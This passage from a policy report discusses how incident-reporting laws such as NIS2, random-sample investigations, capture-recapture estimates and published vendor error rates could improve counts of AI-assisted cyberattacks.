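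When a decision needs a precise number, forecasters should use a range and show where in that range the decision changes. They should also record the origin of each input, so that two figures from one vendor aren't counted as two sources. If replacing the weakest input with a reasonable alternative reverses the decision, it might be better to spend the money on measuring that input first.

### What incident reporting and published methods would add

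Much of the missing data is held privately. Murray and colleagues found little public information about failed attacks, the success of individual steps or the number of attempts, partly because victims fear for their reputations. Laws that require organisations to report incidents can supply some of this data. The EU's NIS2 directive requires organisations in important sectors to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later.

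Such reports provide a denominator that doesn't depend on one company's customer list, and they can arrive quickly. Japan's regulator, for example, had a count for the first half of October 2026 within weeks. The reports can't show what share of attacks use AI unless someone checks for it. A reporting form should separate "we looked and found no sign of AI" from "we did not look", and include a field for the evidence.

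Governments could also pay for thorough investigations of a random sample of incidents. With a sample of 200, the margin of error for a share near 50% would be about seven percentage points, not counting error from AI use that the investigators missed. AI developers could help estimate how many cases were missed by comparing reported incidents with their own logs. If investigators found AI in 60 incidents, developers found it in 50, and 20 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 60 × 50 / 20 = 150. This assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more or less likely to be on the other. The estimate would be too low if investigators are worse at spotting careful attackers who use open models.

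Incident-reporting laws mostly capture successful attacks, so vendors would remain the main source on failed attempts. Vendors could publish how many messages they examined, what they counted as AI and how often their method is wrong, without revealing the signs they look for, which criminals would learn to avoid. Public agencies have some power to encourage this, because vendors value being quoted. If ENISA had a rule against printing percentages without a published error rate, it would have had to ask KnowBe4 to publish one before using the 82.6% figure.
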